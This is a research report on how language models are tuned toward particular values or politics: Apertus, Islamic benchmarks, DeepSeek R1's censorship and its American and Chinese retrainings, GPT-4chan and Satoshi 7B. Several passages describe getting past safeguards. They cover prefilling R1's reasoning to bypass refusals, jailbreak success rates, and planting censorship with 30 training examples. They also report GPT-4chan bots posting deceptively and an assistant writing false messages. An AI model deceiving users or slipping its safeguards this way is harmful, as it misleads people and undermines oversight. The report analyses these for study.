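1. Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model, sorted prompts into controversial and uncontroversial ones. Its labels matched those of human volunteers 73% of the time. After adding controversial prompts from other collections, the team had 72,698 of them.
2. Five Llama and Qwen models answered the controversial prompts while playing various characters, one of them based on the charter. Apertus, which had already been through supervised fine-tuning, wrote ten answers to each prompt.
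3. Qwen3-32B read the whole charter and scored each answer from 1 to 9. The team averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, then had it compare the five best answers in pairs.
4. The team trained Apertus on the results with a method called quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO).

QRPO uses an answer's rank instead of its raw score. The rank R is the share of Apertus's own ten answers that score no higher than the answer in question. Training minimises

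[ R − β log Z − β log(p/p₀) ]²

Here p, p₀ and β mean the same as in DPO, and Z is a constant equal to β(e^(1/β) − 1). The loss is zero when

log(p/p₀) = R/β − log Z

With the team's setting, which gave an average β of about 0.03, the method strongly favours the few answers that the judge rates as fitting the charter best. An answer that equals or beats all ten of Apertus's own has a target probability about 33 times its original probability. The ratio falls to about 1.2 for an answer that equals or beats nine, and to about 1/24 for one that equals or beats eight.

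This gives the judge a lot of influence, and it comes from a company whose chatbots in China must uphold the Chinese state's official values. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the judge on answers that a model had deliberately made worse in stages. This test shows whether the judge can identify bad answers, but not whether it interprets neutrality or federalism as Swiss people do.

Apertus's supervised fine-tuning also included 226 examples based on the charter, and its recommended system prompt includes a summary of it. The main evaluations cover knowledge, reasoning, translation and safety. They don't isolate the effect of the charter training on answers to controversial questions.

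On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests where lower scores are safer, the two versions of Apertus scored 31.9 and 35.2, compared with 7.0 for a 7-billion-parameter ALLaM. The gap was smaller for requests without jailbreaks, at 10.3 and 16.2 against 2.8. The Swiss team chose not to work on jailbreak resistance, partly because anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards by training it further. That reasoning is realistic, but the choice fits poorly with the charter's rule that the model must refuse harmful requests.

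### Tests of Islamic alignment

*JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) reviews the main Islamic benchmarks. Of these, IslamTrust (2025) comes closest to measuring values. It tests agreement with ethical principles on which Sunni scholars have a consensus. *JaleesBench* reports that the best model was 66.5% aligned but doesn't name the models, so the figure isn't evidence for or against value tuning. It may also be out of date. *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026), which describes Fanar's retrieval system for Islamic questions, includes scores from 57.4% to 95.6% on IslamTrust's 406 multiple-choice questions.

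JaleesBench tests whether a model's advice is good for a Muslim user. In one scenario, a colleague keeps taking credit for the user's work, and the user wants to tell the team "what she's really like". This raises the issue of backbiting, which Islam prohibits. After the model answers, the user pushes back, perhaps by flattering it or claiming that a sheikh has given permission. Two language models then score the advice from −1 (harmful) to 1 (excellent), using religious texts chosen for that scenario.

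None of the eight systems had weights tuned to particular values. The one Islamic assistant, Ansari, adds retrieval and prompting to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. When users didn't mention their faith, Ansari scored 0.48 after pushback and Gemini alone scored −0.26. But when Kadous and Olsen told both models that the user was a practising Muslim and gave them a one-page guide to good companionship, Gemini scored 0.70 and Ansari 0.66. Retrieval sometimes did harm. One user wanted to reconcile two brothers by making up kind messages from each to the other. Ansari found a real religious allowance for lying to make peace, misapplied it, and wrote the false messages.

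Value tuning may have more to offer on models that follow such instructions poorly. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, reached only 0.12 with the guide.

*Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues, 2025), an outside comparison that included Fanar before version 2.0, used AI agents to mark articles on Islamic subjects. GPT-4o scored 3.93 for Islamic accuracy, Ansari 3.68 and Fanar 2.76. A model made for Arabic speakers can still write less accurately about Islam, or cite Islamic sources less carefully, than a stronger general model.

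### Who speaks for a faith or a nation?

Zetrix leaves the decision to its board of scholars and covers one school of law at a time. Users can at least know which school's answers they are getting, although a Muslim in Kuala Lumpur who follows another school has to wait for it to be added. Zetrix hopes that other countries will train NurAI on their own data, which would give local institutions more control. Fadzli says no government influences the model, but it came out of a government collaboration, the ASEAN-China AI Lab, and Malaysia's deputy prime minister launched it.

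Fanar's developers want it to reflect national values, but they learned where it fell short partly from user complaints. People who flag answers may be more conservative, or more annoyed, than those who don't. ALLaM's developers avoid the question of whose values it reflects by stating that its output doesn't represent their views or those of any affiliated organisation.

The Swiss team surveyed 163 Swiss residents, and among those who gave an opinion, an average of 97.3% agreed with each article of the charter. Such high agreement is unsurprising, because few people anywhere would object to a chatbot being accurate or polite. Respondents ranked sound knowledge and reasoning as most important and put Article 7, on collective decisions, among the lowest. The team plans to open the charter to wider revision.

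Islamic benchmarks mostly avoid disputed questions. IslamTrust uses consensus principles, and JaleesBench takes its texts from a medieval collection that Muslims of different schools read. *IslamicMMLU* (2026), a test of knowledge, favours no school but covers only Sunni tradition. High scores on these tests therefore reveal little about how a model handles disagreement among Muslims. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), which covers seven schools of law, reports a consensus among scholars that AI may help them with research but must never replace their judgement. On that view, a model could not speak for Islam whatever data it was trained on.

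Sencar and colleagues tried to teach disagreement directly, with a framework under which the model should distinguish consensus from majority and minority opinions. They say the framework doesn't represent what Muslims in general believe. They dropped a small number of examples on which the experts couldn't agree, so the model got no guidance on some of the hardest questions. The three senior experts all preferred the tuned models overall, but even with a shared framework, they often disagreed about which answer to a particular question was better. Their agreement was 0.142, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

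## DeepSeek R1 retrained in opposite political directions

Chinese law requires public generative AI services to follow the state's official values. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built its reasoning model R1 under these rules and published the weights in January 2025, so anyone could change what the model would discuss. Perplexity, an American AI search company, and Microsoft each retrained R1 to discuss subjects that the Chinese government censors. Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained it to avoid those subjects more reliably.

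All of these versions started from R1, which has 671 billion parameters, so they are the closest thing to a natural experiment in value tuning. The comparison isn't controlled, because each team used its own data, and Huawei's published results don't compare its version with the American ones.

### China's rules for chatbots

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023 and cover any service offered to the public in China, including those of foreign companies. *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) quotes Article 4, which requires services to "adhere to the socialist core values" and forbids them to incite subversion or secession, damage the national image or undermine national unity. The article also bans the promotion of terrorism and ethnic hatred, so it combines rules that protect the government with rules that many other countries would accept.

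Under a technical standard from February 2024, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger set, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set it should answer, so a developer can't pass by making it refuse everything about China. The standard also bars blocked material from the training text, which rules out Wikipedia.

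Companies have commercial reasons for caution too. Shares in iFlytek, a Chinese AI company, fell by nearly 10% in October 2023 after its model described Mao Zedong as "narrow-minded" and "intolerant".

These rules apply to services inside China. But DeepSeek trained some of the restrictions into R1's weights, so people who download the model abroad get them too.

### What the original R1 censors

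R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. On subjects that are sensitive in China, it often skips the reasoning and gives a stock reply. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected questions on such subjects from Twitter, Reddit and GPT-4o. They removed any question that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe. From the rest, they kept only those that R1 censored, which left 10,030 questions in English.

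R1 gave a ready-made statement favourable to China in 97.3% of these cases and refused to answer in the rest. For example, when asked about the history behind Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times and that reunification would surely come.

The researchers kept only questions that R1 censored, so the collection can't show how often R1 censors questions. To measure that, they had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions on each of 96 topics. R1 censored every question on 66 topics and more than 90% of the questions on 86. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous economic campaign.

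R1's censorship varied with the language of the question. It censored 99.6% of the 10,030 questions when they were translated into Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship when they asked R1 to summarise or translate sensitive articles, so the restriction seems to depend on whether R1 is asked a direct question rather than on the subject.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, found far less censorship. They asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics taken from articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. R1 returned an error message or a blank reply for 12 topics (1.9%). For another 72 (about 11%), its reasoning contained keywords from the topic but its answer contained none.

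*R1dacted* found more censorship than Qiu and colleagues did, and the two teams' definitions of censorship explain the gap better than the choice of models does. An answer that recites the official position on Taiwan would pass a keyword test because it contains the word "Taiwan", but Naseh and colleagues would count it as censored. Qiu and colleagues suggest that *R1dacted* found more censorship because it used distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate R1. This can't be right, since the high rates in *R1dacted* come from the full R1, and the distilled models censored no more than 0.30% of the same questions.

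Qiu and colleagues also looked for subtler changes. They gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, and treated V3's answer as the one R1 should have given. R1's answers used words such as "government" and "law" less often than V3's, and on broad themes they used "innovation" and "enhance" more often. The researchers link "innovation" and "enhance" to propaganda because they are common in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. This is weak evidence, since the words are also common in business writing. V3 is also a poor standard for an uncensored answer, because it has political restrictions too.

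Training such restrictions into a model takes very little data. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the mixture. The model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Compared with a model trained without the 30 answers, it scored lower on a mathematics test (81.2% versus 84.6%) and slightly higher on a difficult science test (43.4% versus 41.9%).

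As side effects of the training, the model censored more questions on other Chinese political subjects and sometimes answered science questions without reasoning first. Refusals were easier to teach than official statements. Ten examples with an identical refusal produced 98.5% censorship, compared with 82% for ten examples of the official position.

### R1 1776

Perplexity named its version *R1 1776*, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. In the model card, the company describes the information the model provides as "unbiased, accurate, and factual".

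Perplexity asked human experts to identify about 300 topics that China censors, then built a classifier to recognise questions about them in several languages. According to its account in Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*, it used the classifier to collect 40,000 prompts from users who had agreed to let the company train on them. Perplexity wrote factual answers to these prompts, with reasoning in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned R1 on the results. It released the weights under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use.

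*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, describes a test in which Perplexity put 1,000 sensitive questions to several models, and people and AI judges rated how evasive the answers were. The original R1 censored about 85% of its answers and R1 1776 none. DeepSeek-V3 censored about 73%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 5% and GPT-4o none.

Perplexity reported almost no loss of ability. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, which has 30 problems, R1 1776 scored 79.8% and the original 80.96%, a difference of about a third of a problem. Their scores on the other three published benchmarks differed by a few tenths of a percentage point.

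Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said the new model would answer questions such as how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, Sherwood News reported. A slogan in reply to that question is useless to investors, whatever their view of Taiwan, so Perplexity had a commercial reason to remove the restrictions as well as a political one.

Naseh and colleagues confirmed that R1 1776 answers freely, since it censored none of their 10,030 questions. They also found that the original R1 would answer without retraining if they started its reasoning for it. Given an opening such as "Okay, the user is asking", it carried on reasoning and then answered 97.86% of the questions, so it still had the knowledge it was withholding.

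The researchers then compared the two models' answers to 600 of the questions. GPT-4.1 judged the original R1's answer more accurate 58% of the time, and o3, another OpenAI model, preferred it 62.5% of the time. In one example, R1 1776 called the dissident Qin Yongmin a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy. GPT-4.1 rejected both claims and noted that he had signed the manifesto but not written it. R1 1776 may have learned to answer questions about Chinese dissidents with confident claims about famous acts of dissent, even when it has little information about the person.

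These comparisons don't show how many errors either model makes, because the judges only chose the better of two answers. The judges could also have made the same mistakes. Still, the results are a reason to doubt the word "accurate" in Perplexity's description. Perplexity's published test measured whether the model answered, so a false answer would have passed.

### Microsoft's comparison of three versions

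Microsoft trained its own version of R1 on about 350,000 examples in several languages, covering topics on which people had reported bias in the original model. It added 110,000 safety examples from Tulu 3, a public training set. R1 generated the reasoning and answers for both sets, which again suggests that the original model contained knowledge that its answers usually omitted.

The model card for Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* compares the model with the original DeepSeek R1 and with R1 1776. The political test contains 3,300 questions in 11 languages, and the safety test uses 320 harmful requests from HarmBench.

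| Measure | Original R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political questions answered without censorship | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| How well the answers addressed those questions, from 0 to 4 | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| Harmful requests that produced harmful answers | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| Harmful requests that produced harmful reasoning | 39.4% | 32.5% | 13.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.7% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
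| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| School mathematics in English | 97.2% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| School mathematics in Chinese | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |

Both American versions answered nearly all the political questions. Microsoft's version scored higher on how well its answers addressed the questions, but Microsoft designed that measure and was competing with Perplexity.

In mathematics, R1 1776 did almost as well as the original in English but scored more than eight points lower in Chinese. Perplexity's published benchmarks were in English, so they would not have shown this drop. Training a model to discuss Chinese politics could affect how it writes Chinese in general, which could lower its score on unrelated problems in Chinese. But Microsoft's version improved slightly, so removing the restrictions doesn't inevitably cause such a loss.

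R1 1776 gave harmful answers to 154 of the 320 requests, compared with 141 for the original, a difference that could easily be chance. Requests for misinformation accounted for eight of the 13 additional harmful answers. A side effect would be most likely there if Perplexity's training had taught the model to answer any political question. R1 1776's reasoning contained harmful material less often than the original's. Removing the political refusals seems to have left most of the other refusals in place.

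*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's own paper, rates the original model's built-in safety as moderate, similar to that of an early version of GPT-4o, and warns that further fine-tuning could weaken it. In Microsoft's tests, R1 censored its answers to most questions about Chinese politics but gave harmful answers to 44% of harmful requests.

Microsoft's version shows that a developer can remove one kind of refusal while strengthening another. Its harmful answers fell from 141 to 67, but copyright requests, such as those to reproduce protected text, accounted for 39 of that drop of 74. Harmful answers to the 52 cybercrime requests fell only from 27 to 20. The overall rate of 20.9% therefore makes the model seem safer than it is against requests that could cause serious harm.

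### Strengthening the restrictions

Huawei and Zhejiang University announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe in September 2025. DeepSeek apparently wasn't involved in the project. Huawei trained the model on 1,000 of its Ascend chips, according to a Reuters report by Baptista. The project was far larger than the small LoRA projects described earlier, although Huawei doesn't seem to have disclosed the cost.

The model's documentation, Zhejiang University and Huawei's *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, describes safety examples in Chinese and English based on Chinese and foreign laws and on "core values". The examples include reasoning about safety and safe replies. The developers used them for supervised fine-tuning, then trained the model further with reinforcement learning. They published the weights, but running the model takes at least eight Huawei servers.

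Huawei says the model is "nearly 100% successful" at blocking common harmful content. Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*, reports that this covers 14 types of threat, including toxic speech, incitement to crime and politically sensitive content. Huawei's published figure doesn't separate these, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement over the original R1 came from blocking more politically sensitive content.

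When testers disguised their requests, for instance through role-play or coded text, the success rate fell to about 40%. Huawei reports an overall score of 83%, which it says is 8% to 15% better than models such as Qwen-235B and the original R1. That score depends heavily on how many of the requests were disguised.

Huawei says its model lost less than 1% in performance on tests that, according to Jackson, covered knowledge, mathematics and writing about counterfactual situations. Perplexity's R1 1776 also lost about one point on AIME, so on the builders' own tests, moving R1's politics in either direction barely reduced its performance. But Microsoft found an eight-point loss in R1 1776's Chinese mathematics, which is a reason to wait for someone else to test Huawei's model before relying on its figure.

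China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, had already released a different model with the same name. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned R1 and its six distilled versions on about 50,000 examples. Some taught the models to handle risky requests, and others contained ordinary reasoning to keep the safety training from damaging the models' abilities.

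Afterwards, R1's accuracy at recognising content that incited separatism rose by 72 percentage points in a multiple-choice test. Its score on GPQA, a difficult science exam, fell by 1.8 points. Across all seven models, the average refusal rate for risky questions rose from 60.5% to 68.9%, an increase of 8.4 points, although the paper's text gives the increase as 18.39. The models' scores on programming problems fell by between 0.3 and 4.1 points.

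A gain of 72 points means that the original R1 had identified no more than 28% of the separatist content, even though it gives the official position whenever someone asks about Taiwan. DeepSeek may have trained R1 to give set answers to certain questions without training it to recognise separatism in general. This would also explain why R1 summarised and translated sensitive articles without refusing.

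### A restriction that came back

Perplexity also made a smaller, 70-billion-parameter R1 1776 from one of DeepSeek's distilled models. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, examined it with a method that doesn't need a fixed list of questions. They wrote the opening of the model's reasoning so that it would continue with a list of forbidden topics. They then had the model write six requests about each topic and checked whether it refused at least half of them. They used the refused topics as starting points for further searches.

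They tested the model at its normal precision of 16 bits per weight and again after quantizing it to 8 bits. The 8-bit model refused ten groups of topics that the 16-bit model answered. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit model described the protests and the crackdown, while the 8-bit model skipped its reasoning and gave R1's standard refusal.

The problem affected users because Perplexity had evaluated the 16-bit model during development but was running the 8-bit one in the service it sold to other developers. One of its engineers confirmed this to Rager and colleagues, and the company had fixed it by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues saw no refusals when they used Perplexity's service, possibly because they tested it later or reached the larger model.

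Rounding may explain what happened. Simple 8-bit storage allows 255 evenly spaced values. If the largest weight in a group is m, the gap between neighbouring values is

m / 127

For m = 0.5, the gap is about 0.004. Suppose fine-tuning had changed a weight by 0.001. Rounding would usually erase that change, but about one time in four it would move the weight to the next value, four times as far as the training had moved it. Averaged over many weights, the changes are preserved, but with a lot of noise added. If Perplexity's training had only just been enough to make the model answer instead of refusing, the noise could make it refuse again. Rager and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and other ways of quantizing a model might not have the same effect.

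Rager and colleagues found that the distilled model Perplexity started from refused a wide range of Chinese political topics, but in *R1dacted* it censored only 0.15% of the questions. The difference in methods may explain this gap. Rager and colleagues' search followed each refusal to related topics, so it could find restrictions that ordinary questions rarely trigger. The quantization result therefore shows that old refusals can return, but not how often a typical user would have met one.

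The Chinese version, DeepSeek-R1-Safe, has had less scrutiny. It needs eight servers, which few people have, so anyone who wants to run it more cheaply would probably quantize it. Huawei's reported results don't cover how quantization affects its restrictions.

### Inherited politics in Japanese models

Perplexity and Microsoft knew about R1's politics and set out to change them. Many other developers fine-tune Chinese models for other purposes and may never check their politics. By the end of July 2025, six Japanese companies had released at least 19 models based on Qwen or DeepSeek, according to Ito and Takaguchi. Qwen was popular because it was good at Japanese and its licence allowed commercial use.

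Ito and Takaguchi tested four of the Qwen-based models, which they don't name. They asked the models 300 political questions in Chinese from a set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University wrote to test compliance with the rules. A program then searched the answers, counting phrases such as "I cannot answer" as refusals and phrases such as "as an AI language model" as signs of reluctance.

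Chinese models refused or showed reluctance 40.7% of the time on average, Japanese models 11.7% and Western models 5.8%. But two of the four Japanese models never refused, while the other two did so for 11% and 35.7% of the questions.

The refusals alone don't prove that the models had inherited Chinese politics. Llama 2 13B, an American model, refused 21.3% of the time, a higher rate than three of the four Japanese models. Many of the questions were also requests for help with something objectionable, such as using false information and inflammatory language to build support for Uyghur independence. A model with no view on Xinjiang might refuse that request.

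The wording of the answers is better evidence. One Japanese model answered that question by calling the Uyghur independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive" and saying it aimed to overthrow the Chinese government. Another, asked about Taiwan, cited China's constitution and called the island an inseparable part of China. A Japanese company would have no obvious reason to teach its model either answer.

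The developers had continued pretraining all four models on Japanese text, so Ito and Takaguchi couldn't say why the politics disappeared from two models and remained in the others. The reason could be different starting versions of Qwen or different later training. Testing in Chinese may also exaggerate what Japanese users would see, since they would normally write in Japanese, and R1 censored less in Korean and Farsi than in Chinese.

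Not every Chinese model has strong restrictions to pass on. Baichuan 7B, made by another Chinese company, never refused in the same test. In *R1dacted*, Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions when the researchers ran it themselves, but the version on Alibaba's website was much stricter. Developers therefore have to test the Chinese model they download, because they can't tell how restricted it is from its country of origin or its behaviour on a website.

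Some of the Japanese models were registered as "domestic base models" in a government-backed programme. Ito and Takaguchi urge caution about that label, which is fair, since an official could easily take "domestic" to mean that someone in Japan had chosen the model's political answers.

### What "unbiased" and "safe" mean here

Perplexity and Huawei trained the same model, DeepSeek R1, to do opposite things on many questions, though Perplexity describes its version as unbiased and Huawei describes its own as safe. Part of the disagreement is about facts. The Chinese army killed protesters in 1989, and R1 can describe the protests when someone gets past its refusal. On questions like this, a model that answers is more informative than one that doesn't, and people can prefer it without holding any view about how China should be governed.

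Governments disagree about Taiwan's status, but R1 gives the Chinese government's position as if it were undisputed. A model that called Taiwan an independent country without mentioning the dispute would be biased the other way, but it would still have passed Perplexity's test, which looked for evasion and censorship. A fairer answer would explain who governs Taiwan and what the governments involved claim.

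Perplexity chose its 300 topics because China censors them. Training on them gives a model practice in discussing the Chinese government's failings, but not those of the United States or India. To test whether the model is even-handed, someone could ask it about comparable events in several countries, such as killings of protesters, and compare the detail and number of mistakes in its answers. This would also show whether errors like the one about Qin Yongmin are more common when the subject is a critic of China.

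The researchers' own standards aren't neutral either. Naseh and colleagues distinguish "global" censorship, which most models share, from "local" censorship, which is specific to one. This usefully separates refusals to discuss bomb-making from refusals to discuss Tiananmen. However, all their reference models were American, so a restriction shared by American companies would count as global. They also compared R1 and R1 1776 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which they treated as relatively unbiased on China. GPT-4.1 judged the original R1's answers closer than R1 1776's to the OpenAI model's in about 70% of cases. This shows that R1 1776 differs from an OpenAI model, but doesn't establish that it is biased.

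Ito and Takaguchi face the same difficulty with Llama 2. They suggest that its refusals may reflect general Western norms, and they ask where the boundary lies between Chinese political values and Western or Japanese norms. Counting refusals can't answer this, because the total doesn't distinguish a refusal to insult an ethnic group from a refusal to criticise a government.

The term "safe" has a similar problem. The benchmark China Unicom used has a "violation of values" category that includes inciting separatism, promoting terrorism, and spreading violent or pornographic material. A developer could raise a model's score by making it better at refusing to help terrorists or more reluctant to discuss independence for Taiwan. Microsoft's harm score has a less political version of the same flaw, because it covers both song lyrics and chemical weapons.

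The law may matter more than either label to companies that run these models. Microsoft warns that MAI-DS-R1's answers about Chinese governance and history could conflict with local laws. China's rules also apply to foreign companies, so a firm that offered R1 1776 or MAI-DS-R1 to the Chinese public would risk breaking Article 4 with the answers those models were trained to give.

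## GPT-4chan and models trained on a movement's own writing

The companies that retrained DeepSeek R1 wrote or generated new answers for it to learn from. A movement with years of posts, books or articles can instead train a model on its members' existing writing. In 2022, Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and popular YouTuber, trained a model on posts from a far-right message board, though he wanted to imitate its users, not promote their cause. Bitcoin advocates and an alternative-health publisher later built models that do promote their views.

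### Three and a half years of /pol/

Kilcher named his model GPT-4chan after the anonymous forum 4chan. The forum's "Politically Incorrect" board, known as /pol/, is lightly moderated, and many of its users post racist, antisemitic and white supremacist views. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) had already given researchers an archive of the board, with 134.5 million posts in 3.3 million threads from June 2016 to November 2019. Kilcher fine-tuned his base model on a single pass through this archive.

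GPT-4chan was built on GPT-J 6B, a model from the research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI's documentation, *GPT-J 6B*, describes only pretraining, on 402 billion tokens of text. GPT-J had no safety training, so fine-tuning did not have to remove any refusals. EleutherAI advised users to have a person filter the model's output.

Unlike Rozado, who chose the positions he wanted RightWingGPT to take, Kilcher chose none for GPT-4chan. The model learned to write what a user of /pol/ might post next, and it acquired the board's beliefs along with its style. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion opened by KCramer on the model's download page, one commenter describes giving it four harmless tweets and getting offensive replies to three. In one reply, it turned a sentence about climate change that didn't mention Jews into a conspiracy theory about them. Four attempts are too few to estimate how often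 the model responds this way.

In his model card, ykilcher's *GPT-4chan*, Kilcher suggested that the model could help detect toxic text. A program would compare how probable a passage x is under the two models, for example by calculating

score(x) = log P(x | GPT-4chan) − log P(x | GPT-J)

A high score means the passage is more typical of /pol/ than of the general text GPT-J learned from. Kilcher reported promising first results but gave no figures. A detector like this could flag harmless posts that use the board's slang and miss hatred expressed politely.

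### A misleading truthfulness score

Kilcher also publicised that GPT-4chan beat both GPT-J and OpenAI's GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. This surprising result seemed to mean that training on posts from a board full of conspiracy theories had made the model more truthful.

Andrey Kurenkov gives a better explanation in The Gradient. In the multiple-choice version, the wrong options are misconceptions that models learn from the web, so GPT-J and GPT-3 scored worse than random guessing. GPT-4chan scored 0.225, just below the 0.226 expected from guessing. Training on /pol/ had probably erased some of what GPT-J had learned, which moved its answers closer to random and so raised its score. Kurenkov points out that training on random strings of characters should also raise it. GPT-4chan also did better when it wrote its own answers, but the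 benchmark counts even an irrelevant answer as truthful if it states nothing false.

A later remake, frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, had the opposite result. The lab continued pretraining Qwen 2.5 7B on more than two million threads from the same archive and tested the model before and after.

| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 7B | Yotsuba |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 56.33 | 48.54 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.25 | 72.44 |
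| Harder mathematics (Minerva Math) | 36.30 | 27.78 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 36.28 | 37.50 |
| Preference for stereotyped sentences (CrowS-Pairs) | 66.49 | 68.87 |
| Recognising wrong actions (ETHICS, commonsense) | 63.45 | 64.68 |

The developers attribute the model's lower TruthfulQA score to conspiracy theories and satire in the training data. That is plausible, but conspiracy theories don't explain why the mathematics score fell slightly further. Some of the decline may come from incoherent training text, since many threads discuss images that the archive leaves out.

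The model trained on /pol/ made a small gain on ETHICS, and AtakanTekparmak's models with Jewish and Muslim habits also gained a few points there. Few people would credit /pol/ with improving a model's moral judgement, so a small gain on this benchmark can't establish that religious habits improve it. Yotsuba's published tests don't cover refusals.

*Generative Data Refinement* (2025) shows that hostility can be removed from posts before training while keeping their content. The researchers had a language model rewrite /pol/ messages without the toxicity, then trained Google's Flash 8B on the result. The trained model correctly answered 92% of quiz questions about facts in the original posts, more than it had before training. Its writing also became more like a person's, and another Google model failed to recognise its replies as machine-written 31% of the time, up from about 4%. The quiz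 did not test whether the trained model had picked up the posters' opinions.

### The bots, the open letter and Hugging Face

Before he published the model, Kilcher connected it to bots that posted on /pol/ without disclosing that they were bots. They wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, 15,000 of them within 24 hours. Users were confused at first, but recognized the bots by how much they posted. On 3 June 2022 Kilcher released a video about the experiment. He also published the model's weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models.

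In *Automated Trolling*, Vee (2022) writes that Kilcher presented himself as a kind of red-teamer, someone who makes a system produce malicious output to find its weaknesses. Kilcher described the project to The Verge as a prank and said that people on /pol/ expected bots and foul language anyway. He challenged critics to name a harm that earlier models such as GPT-2 or GPT-J couldn't cause just as well.

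Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, objected that many teenagers use the forum and that no users had agreed to take part in an experiment. Kurenkov accepted that someone could build a similar bot from GPT-J, but argued that a ready-trained model saved them much of the work. This is the stronger reply to Kilcher's challenge. Kilcher had kept his bots' code private, but training the model would also have been a serious obstacle for a programmer who knew little about AI. The fact that no victim had been documented after a few days also proves little, since nobody was monitoring what people did with their copies.

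Stanford professors Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated an open letter on 21 June. By 5 July, 360 people had signed it, including Kurenkov and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Liang and Reich (2022) condemned Kilcher for deploying the bots deceptively, but accepted that training a model on toxic speech could be reasonable, for example to detect it.

Hugging Face at first left the model available after an internal debate, although its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the bot experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". His conditions were that Kilcher's video and model card carried clear warnings and that visitors couldn't run the model on its page. He thought researchers could learn from the model, and cited its TruthfulQA score as an example. Critics replied that the main danger remained, because anyone could download the weights and generate thousands of posts. Oakden-Rayner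 proposed a system like those for medical data, in which researchers register and describe their project before they get access.

Hugging Face was already working on a way to restrict access, and Delangue announced a rushed first version on 7 June (Fortune, 2022). The company soon blocked downloads entirely. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times and one user had put a copy on the Internet Archive, so the block made the model harder to find but couldn't remove the existing copies.

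The training posts also stayed public, and Yotsuba's developers used them. They give the model's weights only to researchers they have checked, but invite people to try it on a website. *GPT4chan Series Release* describes two newer models, with 8 and 24 billion parameters. Their maker trained them on 4chan boards other than /pol/, partly because they are fun to talk to.

### Satoshi 7B

Spirit of Satoshi, a group of Bitcoin advocates, wanted a model that would argue for their views. They started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which the French company Mistral had already trained to follow instructions. According to their model card, *Satoshi 7B*, they wrote questions and answers based on Bitcoin literature, libertarian principles and Austrian economics, which strongly favours free markets. They fine-tuned all the model's weights on this material, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO).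 The original repository, LaierTwoLabsInc's *Satoshi-7B*, dates from April 2024 and has a licence that allows commercial use.

Spirit of Satoshi says openly that its model's bias is intentional. When a user asks whether taxation is theft, the model answers yes and mentions no other view. Its users presumably expect this political opinion. Its answer about Bitcoin SV, a rival currency, mixes opinions with factual claims, such as a 99% fall in price relative to Bitcoin. The group warns that the model may give outdated information, and a price comparison learned in training will go out of date quickly.

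The group tested the model on its own 250 questions about Bitcoin and Bitcoin culture, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the one the group expected. Spirit of Satoshi reports that its model equalled or beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in most categories, and won easily on "basedness", its word for rejecting "woke" politics. These results show that the training worked, but not that the model knows more than GPT-4, which could lose points for disagreeing with the group. The model card reports no scores for general ability and no test of refusals, though a model that began with chat training could have lost some of its tendency to refuse.

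*A Bitcoin-native LLM* (2026), an outside proposal for a more technical model, describes Satoshi 7B as focused on education and culture, not on reasoning about how Bitcoin's software works. Its author was arguing for a new model and reports no test of Satoshi 7B. It also names the base model as Zephyr, another relative of Mistral's model, which conflicts with the makers' own model card.

### Brighteon's health models

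Mike Adams, who founded the alternative-health sites Natural News and Brighteon, announced in late 2023 that he would build a chatbot people could run offline. *A quack is launching his own AI chatbot in 2024* (2023), a post on the medical blog Respectful Insolence, quotes an article promoting the plan as a way to avoid censorship by technology companies, governments and drug companies.

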